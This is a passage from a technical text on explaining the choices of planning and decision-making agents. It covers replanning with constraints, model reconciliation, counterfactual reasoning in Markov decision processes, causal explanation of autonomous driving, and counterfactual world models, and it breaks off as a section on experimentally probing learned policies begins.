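Krarup and colleagues turn this into a general method. They translate the user's question, such as "why not the lift?", into a constraint, add it to the planning task, and run the same planner again.

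1. Take the original task, the corridor plan and the question, in the form "Why is the lift not in the plan, rather than being in it?"
2. Add a new fact, "the robot has taken the lift", which is false at the start. Make it an effect of the lift action, and add it to the goal.
3. Run the planner on the altered task. It now has to deliver the parcel and use the lift, so it returns the lift plan, which takes 6 minutes.
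4. Check that the new plan also works in the original task.
5. Show the two plans side by side. The corridor takes 5.8 minutes and the lift 6, so the lift would add 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds.
6. Let the user stop or ask another question, which adds a further constraint.

Other questions need different constraints. To forbid an action, one adds a fact that is true at the start and must be true at the end, and makes the action turn it false. Forbidding the action answers "why is the action in the plan at all?", the most common type among 168 questions that 15 people asked Krarup and colleagues about three plans. To restrict an action to a period, one gives it a precondition that is true only during that period. Users can combine constraints, and for every valid plan there is some series of constraints that leaves it as the only solution. A short list of question types is therefore enough,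 in principle, to reach any alternative a user has in mind.

Both figures in step 5 are hypothetical, and Krarup and colleagues also call the new plan hypothetical. If someone asks the question after the trip, the program has to plan with the figures the robot had when it set out, not with what the robot has since learned about today's blockage.

The method works with an existing planner and adds little waiting time. Krarup and colleagues randomly generated 840 constrained problems from three standard planning benchmarks. Where the planner found a solution, the median extra time was under 4 seconds for each of the original problems. In a second test on 30 problems, the planner could still solve 20 within five minutes after twelve constraints were added one after another.

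But comparing plans does not show how the planner chose between them. Most planners for large problems search by rules of thumb and stop at a plan that is good enough, so they may never have evaluated the user's alternative. In these tests, the constraint often led to a better plan than the original. In one case, the total duration fell from about 256 to 171 because the constraint cut off an unproductive part of the search. When that happens, the faithful answer to "why not B?" is that B is better but the planner did not find it.

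### When the alternative is pointless or impossible

A planner can also satisfy the constraint drawn from a user's question without answering the question. In the warehouse, a user asks why Tom does not set up shelf 4. The planner sends Tom to set it up and otherwise keeps the original plan, which raises the total time from 20 to 23 minutes. The user probably had some use for the shelf in mind, but the constraint did not require the planner to find one, so setting up the shelf appears to waste three minutes.

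Krarup and colleagues therefore describe a stricter constraint that requires a chain of causal links from the user's action to a goal. They mark every fact that the action produces, pass the mark on to the effects of any later action that relies on a marked fact, and require at least one goal to carry the mark. In the new plan, which takes 29 minutes, Tom carries a pallet to shelf 4, unloads it, reloads it and takes it to its destination. Tom now has to set up shelf 4 before he can unload the pallet there, but the unloading is pointless. A program that explained this plan by its causal links would report that Tom set up shelf 4 in order to deliver the pallet, and every link in that explanation would be correct.

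Sometimes no plan satisfies the constraint. Jerry cannot get the second pallet to its shelf between minutes 11 and 13, so a user who asks for this gets no plan to compare. "It can't be done" is then a good start to an explanation, provided that the planner has proved it. In 86 of the 840 constrained problems, the planner ran out of time, usually after three minutes, without finding a plan, so it is unknown whether one existed. For tasks with durations and numerical quantities, no procedure can determine in every case whether a plan exists. An agent whose search ran out of time should report only that it found no plan, since one may still exist.

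Even a proof that no plan can meet the user's constraint does not tell the user why. The system that Krarup and colleagues built shows only that planning has failed, and the user then goes back to an earlier plan or tries a different constraint. If the programmers have barred the robot from the lift, a user who asks "why not the lift?" should be told about the ban, which replanning alone will not reveal.

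### The least change that would allow another plan

In *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) start from a property that the user wants a plan to have. Their method looks for the smallest change to the task that would make such a plan possible. In their example, a driver has to deliver meat and coffee, but no plan exists because he is at a coffee shop, the truck and the goods are at a depot, and he cannot walk between the two. If he started at the depot, there would be a plan.

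The user writes the property in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the truck does not visit the butchery until it has visited the coffee shop". A *counterfactual scenario* is the nearest altered task that has a suitable plan. The *existential* version requires at least one valid plan to have the property, while the *universal* version requires that a valid plan exist and that all valid plans have the property. For instance, adding the truck's return to the depot to the goal ensures that every valid plan ends with the truck there.

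"Nearest" depends on how one counts changes. When the starting state may change, Gigante and colleagues count each fact that switches between true and false. By that count, the smallest change that helps the stranded driver is to put him at the depot while leaving him at the coffee shop, which takes one switch instead of two. The method therefore lets users add *plausibility constraints*, such as that the truck cannot be in two places at once, but somebody has to think of these constraints and write them down.

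The method has a similar difficulty with goals, because it measures a change to a goal by counting the final states that the change adds or removes. If the original goal leaves ten true-or-false facts open, it allows 1,024 final states. Adding the single condition "the truck is at the depot" would rule out 512 of them, so the method may count a six-word condition as hundreds of changes.

The paper's main results concern how much time and memory the computation needs. If the starting state may differ in up to K facts, a program can test each possible starting state in turn to see whether the altered task has a plan with the property. With 100 facts and K = 3, there are 166,751 starting states, each with its own planning problem. Testing them all may take a very long time, but the program can reuse the same memory for each one.

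For preconditions, the existential version has a neater solution. The program gives every action a copy that has no preconditions, then finds a plan with the wanted property that uses these copies as few times as possible. Wherever the plan uses a copy, the original action's precondition must be relaxed.

There are six cases, because the change can be to the starting state, the goal or the preconditions, and each has an existential and a universal version. Gigante and colleagues prove that five of them are PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may need an enormous amount of time, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. Deciding whether an ordinary planning task has any plan is also PSPACE-complete. For the sixth case, in which preconditions may change and all plans must have the property, they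 prove only an upper limit, which is much higher. They conclude that the method is practical, but they base this on worst-case analysis and report no running times. They leave efficient algorithms to future work.

If the programmers have barred the delivery robot from the lift, the existential scenario for "the robot takes the lift" is the same task without the bar. The comparison reveals the bar, which the recipient didn't know about. However, the robot would still take the corridor in that scenario, because the definition requires only that a lift plan be valid, not that it be optimal. If the robot was already allowed to use the lift, a valid lift plan exists, so the least change is no change. The method can therefore show what would make a plan possible or unavoidable, but not what would make the robot prefer it.

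In *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026) survey work that alters a planning task to get a different result. They sort it by what changes: the objects and facts in the model, the actions, the starting state or the goal. They found no planning research that changes actions to allow lower-cost plans, and none that invents new actions from scratch. In their example, a truck has to deliver two packages. Possible changes include adding a second truck, adding a road or, if fuel ran low, letting the truck leave both packages short of their destinations. Existing planners mostly handle each kind of change separately and cannot compare one kind with another, so a dispatcher who asks what would have to be different gets only the kind of answer the engineer built in. Like much of the literature on explanation, the survey uses "counterfactual" more broadly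 than Pearl does.

### Correcting the user's picture of the task

So far we have changed the planner's task and kept the user's beliefs fixed, but often a plan puzzles the user only because she is mistaken about a fact. Suppose she thinks the corridor is blocked half the time. She then expects the trip to take 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 minutes by corridor and 6 by lift, so the robot's choice of the corridor looks wrong. Once she learns that the chance of a blockage is 0.3, she expects the corridor to take 5.8 minutes and can see why the robot chose it.

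*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan, Zhang and Kambhampati, 2017) builds a theory on this. *Model reconciliation* treats an explanation as a set of corrections to the user's model of the task that make the agent's plan the best one in that model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) formalizes this condition. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) the cost of the best plan in M. An explanation is *complete* if C(π, M′) = C\*(M′), where M′ is the user's model after the corrections. In the example, the corridor plan initially takes 7 minutes in the user's model, while the best plan takes 6. After the correction, both take 5.8 minutes.

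A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest set of corrections to the user's model that makes the plan optimal in that model. It leaves out corrections to false beliefs that don't affect whether the plan is optimal. For example, the user may think the lift takes 8 minutes in the rush hour when it takes 10, but this makes no difference at an off-peak hour. To find the smallest set, a program can try each single correction, then each pair, and so on, and check each time whether the plan has become optimal in the corrected model.

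The search can take a lot of computation. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) examines a related problem in propositional logic, where the smallest explanation of a conclusion is the smallest set of known statements that implies it. Suppose we know that the robot took either the corridor or the lift, that the lift requires a pass, that the robot has no pass, and that the lift keeps a log. The first three statements imply that the robot took the corridor, so the fourth is unnecessary. Deciding whether some set of at most k statements is enough belongs to a class one step above NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Checking a candidate set is hard in this problem because it requires ruling out every situation in which the statements are true and the conclusion is false.

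One cruder alternative is to give the user every difference between the two models. Another, which *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study* (2018) calls a *plan patch*, corrects only her beliefs about actions in the plan. This will convince her that the robot can carry out the plan, but not that the plan is the best available. If she is right about the corridor but wrongly thinks that the lift takes 5 minutes off-peak, a plan patch won't correct her, because the lift is not in the plan. She will still expect the robot to take the lift.

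The smallest explanation may work only because the user still has other mistaken beliefs about the robot. In an example from the 2017 paper, a robot tucks in its arm before moving, and a user accepts the plan once she is told why. She later learns that the robot must also crouch before it moves. Because she doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, she now thinks the robot skipped a step. A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the shortest one that stays valid whatever else the user learns about the robot's model. It is longer, but better for a user who will keep working with the robot and learning about it.

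The original method of model reconciliation requires the agent to know what the user believes, but a robot that meets a stranger in a corridor does not know this. Krarup and colleagues mention a later version by Sreedharan that works with a range of possible user models. They object more strongly to the requirement that the agent's plan be optimal, since for tasks with durations and numbers an agent often cannot find the optimal plan or prove that it has found it. Some disagreements are also about preferences. A recipient who knows all the figures may still want the robot to take the lift because she dislikes robots in the corridor, and correcting her beliefs about blockages will not change that.

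The agent also corrects the recipient only towards its own model, even when that model is wrong. If building work has raised the true chance of a blockage to 0.4, the corridor takes 6.4 minutes on average and the recipient was right to expect the lift. The agent would still "correct" her estimate to 0.3, and she would accept a bad plan because of that error.

*Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2023) defines a counterfactual explanation of a plan as the nearest plan the agent could carry out that leads to the opposite outcome. For example, if a robot picks up a glass object, drops it and repairs it, the object ends up whole. If the robot leaves out the repair, the object ends up broken. If the object is not fragile, the robot has to add a step to break it, chilling it before the drop.

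One of Belle's measures of nearness is the difference in length between the two plans. This is crude, since any other plan with the same number of steps is at distance zero, whatever the steps are. Another measure compares how many kinds of fact each plan involves. He recommends combining the two measures because the second alone allows irrelevant actions.

Belle then separates what is true from what the agent knows, and assumes that the user knows the truth. Suppose the robot drops a glass object and it breaks, but the robot knows neither that it was glass nor that it has broken. The user can suggest a missing action, which is to check the material before dropping the object, or she can tell the robot that the object is glass. If the robot has a false belief, the explanation names both that belief and the truth that should replace it. In the building work example, the recipient would give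 the robot the figure 0.4 and the robot would withdraw 0.3. Belle's account covers alternative plans and corrected beliefs with one definition, but nobody has yet tested the logic as a working system, and it assumes that the robot is right about how its actions work.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what the person does not yet know.

| What the user wants to know | Method | Answer for the robot | What the method takes for granted |
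|---|---|---|---|
| What is this step for? | Causal links | To reach the other wing and hand over the parcel | She is not thinking of another way to get there |
| Why not my alternative? | Replanning | The lift would take 6 minutes instead of 5.8 | The planner can express her alternative as a constraint |
| Why did I expect something else? | Model reconciliation | The corridor is blocked 30% of the time, not half | The agent knows her beliefs, and its plan is optimal |
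| What would make my alternative possible? | Counterfactual scenario | Removing the rule that bars the robot from the lift | Somebody has specified which changes are realistic |

A user may know every figure but not have done the arithmetic. Reconciliation then has nothing to correct, whereas replanning gives her the result. When an agent does not know what the user believes, replanning is the safer start because it needs no model of her. If she replies that the corridor cannot possibly take 5.8 minutes, the agent has learned where their models differ and can give her the figure for blockages.

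None of these methods can detect an error in the agent's model. Step 4 of replanning checks the new plan against the same task that produced the old one, so a wrong blockage rate distorts the plan, the alternative and the comparison. But if the explanation includes the rate, someone who knows better can challenge it. A person who works next to the corridor can challenge "the corridor is blocked 30% of the time", but would find little to dispute in "5.8 minutes against 6".

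An agent may also misread the foil. Krarup and colleagues retell a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied that he did it because that was where the money was. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything. Krarup and colleagues' system avoids this problem by having users build the question from a menu, which makes the alternative explicit. An agent that takes questions in ordinary language could state the foil in its answer ("compared with taking the lift, ..."), so that the user can tell if the agent has guessed wrong.

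Ties between plans are harder to explain, because there may be no reason for the choice. If the corridor were blocked exactly one time in three, it would average 6 minutes, the same as the lift, and the planner would return whichever plan its search reached first. The faithful answer would be that either route would have done. Replanning would only show that both routes average 6 minutes. Reconciliation would offer no correction to a user with accurate beliefs, because a complete explanation only has to show that no plan is better than the chosen one, even if another is equally good.

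## Computing what would have happened when outcomes are uncertain

The planner in the last section used an average time of 5.8 minutes for the corridor, although no single trip takes 5.8 minutes. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) includes the uncertainty that this average leaves out. It consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, a reward for each action in each state, and *transition probabilities*, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward.

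The transition probabilities and rewards in a Markov decision process (MDP) are enough to choose an action and to state what the agent expected from each option. After a failure, people often want to know whether the other option would have worked this time, and the MDP does not contain that information.

### Why success rates leave the answer open

Suppose the delivery robot comes to a closed door. It can push the door with its arm, which works half the time, or send a radio signal to the door's motor, which works 80% of the time. It pushes, and the door stays shut. How likely is it that the signal would have opened the door?

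Given that pushing failed, the chance that the radio would have worked is between 60% and 100%. It is 80% only if the failed push is no evidence about the radio. On 100 occasions like today's, pushing would work on 50 and the radio on 80, but these success rates don't determine how often both would work. Both can work on at most 50 occasions, so at least 30 of the radio's 80 successes must be among the 50 occasions when pushing fails. The chance is therefore at least 30/50, or 60%. If the radio would work on all 50 of those occasions, the chance is 100%.

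Each figure is right for some kind of door.

| What varies between occasions | Chance that the radio would have worked after a failed push | Occasions in 100 when pushing works and the radio does not |
|---|---|---|
| The stiffness of the door, which hinders the arm more than the motor | 0.6 | 0 |
| Stiffness, which affects only the arm, and interference, which affects only the radio | 0.8 | 10 |
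| The power supply: a magnetic lock defeats the arm while the power is on, and the radio fails only in some power cuts | 1 | 20 |

In all three rows, the radio opens the door 30 more times in 100 than pushing does, so it is the better first choice. An engineer could test both methods thousands of times without learning which row describes her situation. The rows differ in how likely the radio would have been to work on a particular occasion when pushing failed, and in how often switching to the radio would have turned a success into a failure.

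This is a small case of the causal hierarchy theorem, since trials of each method are interventions and the question is counterfactual. In *WhatIf*, Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) prove the same point for outcomes on a continuous scale, using two models. In both, one action produces a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The other action produces the same number in the first model and that number with its sign reversed in the second. Each action on its own produces the same bell curve in both models, but switching actions never changes the outcome in the first and almost always changes it in the second. Data on what followed each action therefore determine the average effect of switching, but not its effect on a given occasion or the chance that it does harm.

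### The Gumbel-max model

Getting a single answer requires an added assumption about how chance determines the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) uses the *Gumbel-max model*, which comes from earlier work by Oberst and Sontag. Each possible outcome of an action gets a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number, and the outcome with the highest score happens. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, which ensures that each outcome happens exactly as often as its probability requires.

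To answer a counterfactual question, one keeps the random numbers that fit what happened and replaces the probabilities with those of the other action. When the robot pushes, success and failure both have probability 0.5, so the outcome with the larger random number occurs. The door stayed shut, so failure had the larger number. With the radio, the logarithms are −0.22 for success (probability 0.8) and −1.61 for failure (probability 0.2), a difference of 1.39. Failure now occurs only if its random number exceeds that of success by more than 1.39, which happens on 20 occasions in 100. Of the 50 occasions when pushing fails, the radio would also fail on 20 and would succeed on 30. The Gumbel-max answer is therefore 0.6, the lowest value consistent with the success rates.

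The reason is a property called *counterfactual stability*. Roughly, the outcome that happened would have happened anyway, unless the change of action favoured some other outcome more. Let p be the probability of an outcome in the actual case and q its probability in the imagined one. If q/p for the observed outcome is at least as large as q/p for another outcome, there is no chance under the model that the other outcome would have occurred instead. Suppose the push had opened the door. The ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for success and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for failure, so the radio would certainly have opened the door too. Out of 100 occasions, the 50 when pushing works are therefore all among the 80 when the radio works. The radio then works on 30 of the 50 occasions when pushing fails, which gives the answer of 0.6. Stability alone determines this answer because there are only two outcomes. When there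 are more, it can allow a range of answers, and the Gumbel formula selects one.

Stability is a reasonable assumption when one action is a stronger version of the other, as with the motor and the arm on a stiff door. It is false for the door with the magnetic lock, because the power supply that makes the arm fail also lets the radio work. The Gumbel-max model would still give 0.6 for that door, although the true answer is 1, and no one could detect the error from the success rates.

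### Finding the few actions that mattered

Most decisions come in sequences, and a person looking back on a bad result wants to know which decisions to regret. Tsirtsis and colleagues search for the best alternative sequence that differs from the actual one in at most k actions.

1. For each step of the actual sequence, draw many sets of random numbers that fit the observed transition. Tsirtsis and colleagues draw 1,000.
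2. Use them to estimate where each action would have led from each state at that step, given the luck of that occasion.
3. Add a counter to the state that records how many actions have already changed.
4. Work backwards from the last step. At each state, compare keeping the actual action with making the best change that the remaining budget allows.

The fourth step is *dynamic programming*, which solves a long problem by solving its shorter endings first. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting in state s with c changes left. It is the larger of two quantities:

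- keeping the actual action a: R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c)
- changing to the best other action b: R(s, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, b) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

R is the reward, P is the counterfactual probability from the second step, and the sums run over all next states s′. With n states, m actions and T steps, computing time grows in proportion to n²mTk.

Suppose the robot pushed at two doors on one trip and neither opened. The first failure delayed it by 2 minutes and the second by 10. If the radio would have worked with probability 0.6 at each door, using it at the first would have saved 1.2 minutes on average, and using it at the second would have saved 6. With k = 1, the method picks the second door. These doors do not affect each other, but in general an early change can lead to a state where the later actions no longer make sense. The method therefore returns a policy that adapts to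 what happens after the change, and a program draws example sequences from that policy to show people.

Tsirtsis and colleagues tried this on records of 73 patients with mild to moderate depression, who had 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy in a clinical trial. The state was one of five severity levels based on a questionnaire, and the action was the session's theme, chosen from a list of 11. With up to three changes of theme, most patients would have done only slightly better, and the average improvement exceeded 3% for one patient in five. The researchers took this to mean that most therapists had chosen themes almost as well as possible.

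For one patient, the average improvement was 9.5%. The suggested changes clustered around three sessions, the first when the patient had begun to get worse after an earlier recovery. The method mostly suggested replacing cognitive restructuring, which works on patterns of thought, with behavioural activation, which works on what the patient does. A clinical psychologist from the original trial found this sensible because restructuring is very hard to apply when symptoms are severe.

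Her opinion is the only outside check on the result. The computed improvement cannot be negative, because the method can always repeat what the therapist did, so a positive figure does not support the model. The model also assumes that a therapist's choice of theme depends only on severity level and unrelated chance. If therapists saved certain themes for patients who seemed ready for them, the records would be misleading in the same way as the logs of rush-hour lift trips. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on the structural model they chose, and recommend trying others.

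The number of explanations a person can compare also limits k in practice. In simulated tests with 20 states and 10 actions, the number of distinct explanations for one case rose quickly with k when outcomes were very uncertain. A therapist can compare a handful of alternatives, and the therapy data produced fewer than ten for k up to 4.

### A causal model of the agent's own calculation

Knowing that behavioural activation would have helped does not explain why the therapist chose something else. For an agent that solves an MDP, the reasons for a choice are in the calculation that turned probabilities and rewards into a policy. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) represents that calculation as a structural causal model, with the agent's choice as the final effect.

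The method uses two graphs. The first links the features of the current state to the action and keeps the policy fixed. For the delivery robot's choice between corridor and lift, these features might include the time of day. Changing it from off-peak to rush hour leaves the robot in the corridor, so the time of day made no difference to today's choice. The second graph links rewards, transition probabilities and the estimated values of later states to the policy itself. If the chance of a blockage rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the robot switches to the lift at off-peak hours, so the blockage rate affected the choice.

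A program searches these graphs for the smallest set of variables whose actual values produced the action and whose other possible values could have prevented it. The definition also lets the program alter other variables during the test. This matters when either of two factors was enough to produce the action, as with the two soldiers in Pearl's firing squad, because changing only one would have no effect.

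An engineer can use a single framework to explain the same choice in terms of the state, the rewards or the probabilities. Earlier methods typically used only one kind of variable, such as state features or rewards. The paper opens with the example of a self-driving car that has stopped behind a truck. The passenger wonders whether the car is waiting for the truck to move, looking for a chance to pass or dealing with a fault.

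The problem of the closed door does not arise here because the same probabilities and rewards always give the same calculated values, even though the world contains luck that nobody can observe. Nashed and colleagues prove that their graphs preserve the cause-and-effect relations of the agent's reasoning when the task has a fixed number of steps. The guarantee covers only agents that compute their policy this way, since for a learned policy that merely takes the same actions, the graph would describe a calculation the agent never performed.

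### Rewinding a drive and running it again

A structural causal model of traffic would need equations for how each vehicle reacts to every other, and the equations would change from moment to moment. CEMA, the system Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues present in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), instead needs only a simulator that can generate plausible continuations from a given moment.

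In one of CEMA's test cases, a car cuts in front of a self-driving car and slows down, and the self-driving car changes lanes. A passenger asks why. CEMA rewinds the record to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 continuations. The self-driving car changes lanes in some of them but not others. CEMA then looks for two kinds of cause.

*Goal-based* causes, which Gyevnar and colleagues call teleological, concern what the car gains. CEMA averages each part of the reward, such as travel time or collisions, separately over the continuations with and without the lane change, then ranks the parts by the difference between the two averages. Here the time to reach the destination differed most, so CEMA's answer was that changing lanes would shorten that time.

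*Mechanistic* causes concern what the other vehicles do. To find them, CEMA rewinds further, to the start of the self-driving car's previous action. It describes each continuation by simple features, such as "vehicle 1 is slower than us", and fits a statistical model that uses these features to predict whether the lane change occurs. The features with the most weight become the explanation. CEMA fits separate models for the time before the lane change and the time after it begins, because the same behaviour can make a lane change more likely at one moment and less likely at another. When the passenger asked why changing lanes was faster, CEMA answered that the other vehicle would be slower, and then that it would decelerate and turn right.

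This way of ranking causes comes from a psychological theory by Quillien and Lucas. They propose that people imagine variations on what happened and pick out the factors that correlate with the outcome across them.

The causes CEMA identified agreed with experts' explanations in all four driving scenarios that Gyevnar and colleagues tested. CEMA still found the main causes with 20 vehicles on the road, which produced 180 features, most of them irrelevant. Its ranking of causes remained stable with far fewer than 100 simulations and with much vaguer predictions of what other drivers would do. In a survey, participants rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as ones that other people had written.

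The simulated drives are hypothetical in the terms used here, although Gyevnar and colleagues call them counterfactual. CEMA rewinds to an earlier moment, keeps everything that happened before it, and resamples the chance events that follow. This helps explain why the car changed lanes, but it does not show whether staying in lane would have been slower on this particular drive.

CEMA also finds mechanistic causes by correlation across simulated drives, rather than by changing one vehicle's behaviour while holding the rest fixed. For example, a car behind might brake because the self-driving car moved in front of it. After the lane change began, that braking would correlate with it, so CEMA could give the braking a high weight as a cause, even though it is an effect. Analysing the earlier period separately reduces this risk but does not remove it in the later period.

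### Letting a language model question the simulator

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a successor to CEMA that runs such interventions directly. AXIS gives a language model a description of the drive and four simulator commands, which remove a vehicle, add one, change what a vehicle does from a chosen moment, or look up what a vehicle was doing. The model drafts an explanation after each result and can make up to ten queries before writing the final version.

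For a similar lane change, the model first removed the car that had cut in, and the self-driving car stayed in its lane. The model then kept the self-driving car in its lane with the other car present, which reduced both safety and efficiency. It treated a third vehicle, which had only been giving way, as irrelevant. The final explanation was that the other car's lane change had blocked the self-driving car's path and slowed it.

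Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with five language models from 2024 and 2025. A different language model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for agreement with an expert's account, then used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. In each cell, the first figure is for the language model alone and the second is for the same model with AXIS.

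| Language model | Correctness (1 to 5) | Share of goals predicted | Share of next actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00, 3.23 | 0.59, 0.73 | 0.59, 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64, 3.18 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.59, 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14, 3.59 | 0.45, 0.64 | 0.27, 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59, 4.23 | 0.55, 0.68 | 0.59, 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73, 4.00 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.59, 0.50 |

Correctness rose for all five models, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the standard errors are around 0.3, as large as some of the gains. For AXIS, the researchers also reported the draft that the judge had scored highest for correctness and preference combined, which favours a method that produces a draft in every round. Predictions of the next action improved for two models and got worse for three. Without an explanation, the judge correctly predicted 56% of goals and 53% of next actions,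 so the explanations from DeepSeek-R1 with AXIS did not improve the judge's predictions.

AXIS failed when another driver behaved irrationally. The language models seemed to rely on the assumption that everyone follows the rules of the road, so they never queried the simulator about what would happen if somebody broke them. They also performed poorly when a hidden vehicle was the cause. The simulator can only run the scenarios it is given, and here those depended on the language model's assumptions about normal driving.

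### Learned models that reuse the same luck

A learned world model used as a simulator normally samples new random factors for every prediction. Two papers from 2026 describe *counterfactual world models*, which take an observed transition and predict what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action and the random factors had been the same.

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) compares the difference between ordinary and counterfactual world models to the difference between generating a picture and editing one. It uses the browser game in which a dinosaur runs through a desert and has to jump over cacti or duck under birds. The game places the obstacles at random, whatever the player does. To simulate a jump, an ordinary world model must also generate the obstacles, whereas a counterfactual one can copy them from the recorded game and change only the dinosaur.

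To build such a model, Kim and colleagues first trained an ordinary model that produces each image by gradually refining random noise. Given a recorded transition, they ran the process backwards to find noise that would have produced it, then ran it forwards from the same noise with a different action. In the resulting images, the obstacles stayed much closer to the recorded ones than in the ordinary model's predictions.

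The researchers used these predictions to train players. Each player compares the reward it got with the rewards other actions would have earned under the same luck, so luck with the obstacles does not make a poor action look good. Over 15 training runs, players trained this way hit 3.77% of obstacles on average, compared with 7.89% for players trained with an ordinary world model. Results for the ordinary model had a spread of 14 percentage points between runs, so a few very bad runs may account for much of the gap.

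Kim and colleagues acknowledge that many structural causal models can fit the same transition probabilities. They prove that the choice among these models does not bias their training method, provided the counterfactuals are exact for the chosen model. The choice affects only how noisy the learning is. This is because learning a policy depends on averages, and in the table of doors the radio's average advantage is 30 in 100 in every row. Explaining one failed push does depend on the choice of model, because the answer is 0.6 in one row and 1 in another. A counterfactual world model can therefore be good enough to train an agent and still explain a particular case wrongly.

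Yang and colleagues try to make counterfactual predictions more accurate by building physical structure into the model. In their example, a robot arm pushes a red block into a blue one. The model infers the blocks' masses and friction from their movement, then keeps these fixed while working out which contacts a different action would have created. For instance, if the arm had grasped the red block, the blocks might not have collided. Before changing plans, the robot would also estimate how often the new plan does worse than the old one under the same conditions, and reject it if that happens too often. The paper describes how to test this approach but reports no experimental results.

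Masses stay the same whichever way the arm moves, so this assumption is better supported than a formula chosen for convenience. It is harder to justify for the remaining randomness. Yang and colleagues add a consistency check in which the model predicts the result of another action, infers the circumstances from that result, and must then recover what actually happened. However, both models in their proof would pass this check, because reversing a number's sign twice restores it, just as leaving it alone does.

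### Whether anyone can check the answer

The statistician Philip Dawid raised the underlying objection in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000). Nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient on the same occasion, so no data can confirm or refute an assumption about how the two outcomes are related. Dawid argued that conclusions should not rest on such assumptions, and that they are not needed to choose a treatment, because the distribution of outcomes under each option is enough.

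He is right about choices, and Kim and colleagues' proof extends the point to learning a policy. But people also ask whether a particular failure was avoidable, and an agent that has to account for what it did can't always decline to answer. It can answer in several ways without claiming to know more than it does.

One approach is to use an environment that can be reset. Yang and colleagues propose copying a simulator at a chosen moment and running a different action with the same *seed*, the number that fixes a program's random draws. Both outcomes can then be observed inside the simulator. For an agent that plays a game or works on files in a restorable copy of a computer, the simulator may be the same environment it acted in, in which case Dawid's objection carries little weight.

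For a robot in a building, the replay only shows what the simulator would have done. Suppose the program draws one random number between 0 and 1 for each attempt at the door, and a push works if the number is below 0.5. If the programmer wrote that the radio works when the number is below 0.8, the radio works in 60% of the replays of failed pushes. If she wrote that it works when the number is above 0.2, it works in all of them. Both programs have the correct overall success rates for pushing and for the radio, and the programmer may never have thought about the difference.

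A second way is to report the whole range. Let f be the failure rate of the action the agent tried and b the success rate of the alternative. The chance that the alternative would have worked lies between (b + f − 1)/f and b/f, cut off at 0 and 1. For the door, this gives 0.6 to 1, so the robot can truthfully report that the radio would probably have worked. If pushing succeeded 90% of the time, the formula would give 0 to 1, and the robot would have to report that nobody can tell from the success rates whether the radio would have worked.

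Recording more about the circumstances can narrow the range. If the robot at the magnetic lock had recorded that the power was on, the answer would be 1 without any assumption about luck, because in that state pushing never works and the radio always does.

Some counterfactuals can also be sampled physically. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) work out which ones, given that nobody can rerun the same case. For example, on the days when staff chose the robot's route, a computer could record each choice and then sometimes override it at random. The robot would then take the lift on some trips that staff meant to send by corridor. These trips would take 6 minutes on average, compared with 7 minutes for a lift trip at a random time, because staff only chose the corridor off-peak. The 6 minutes is a counterfactual average, the time by lift for trips that would otherwise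 have gone by corridor. The computer can measure it without a model of the building.

No such experiment can show what the radio would have done at the exact moment of the failed push. The closest an engineer can get is to try the radio immediately after each failed push and record the results over many failures. If the radio works almost every time, the magnetic lock becomes a better explanation than the stiff door. This assumes that the cause of the failure lasts for a few seconds and that the push itself did not change anything. The engineer can at least investigate these assumptions by varying the delay or inspecting the door.

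## Finding out what drives a learned policy by experiment

A symbolic planner's reasons are in its model, and the reasons of an agent that solves a Markov decision process are in its calculation. A policy learned by trial and error usually has no such record of its reasons. It is typically a neural network, which turns an observation into an action through a long series of sums and multiplications, and none of its numbers is labelled with a reason such as "prefer short trips". An engineer can print out every number and still not know why a robot turned left, so she has to guess the reason and then test her guess.

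Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind describe a five-step method for finding out by experiment what drives a learned policy in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2020). The analyst treats the agent as a *black box*, observing only its inputs and behavior.

1. Probe the agent. Put it in test environments, change things and watch, to get an idea of which variables might matter.
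2. State the rival hypotheses as a causal model with a handful of variables, such as the position of a reward and the direction the agent takes.
3. Intervene in a simulator, which can rewind a run to any step, change the world, the agent's memory or the random seed, and continue from there.
4. Estimate the probabilities in the model from many runs, usually 1,000.
5. Query the model at any of Pearl's three levels, and check the answers in the simulator where possible.

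### Agents that look alike until someone intervenes

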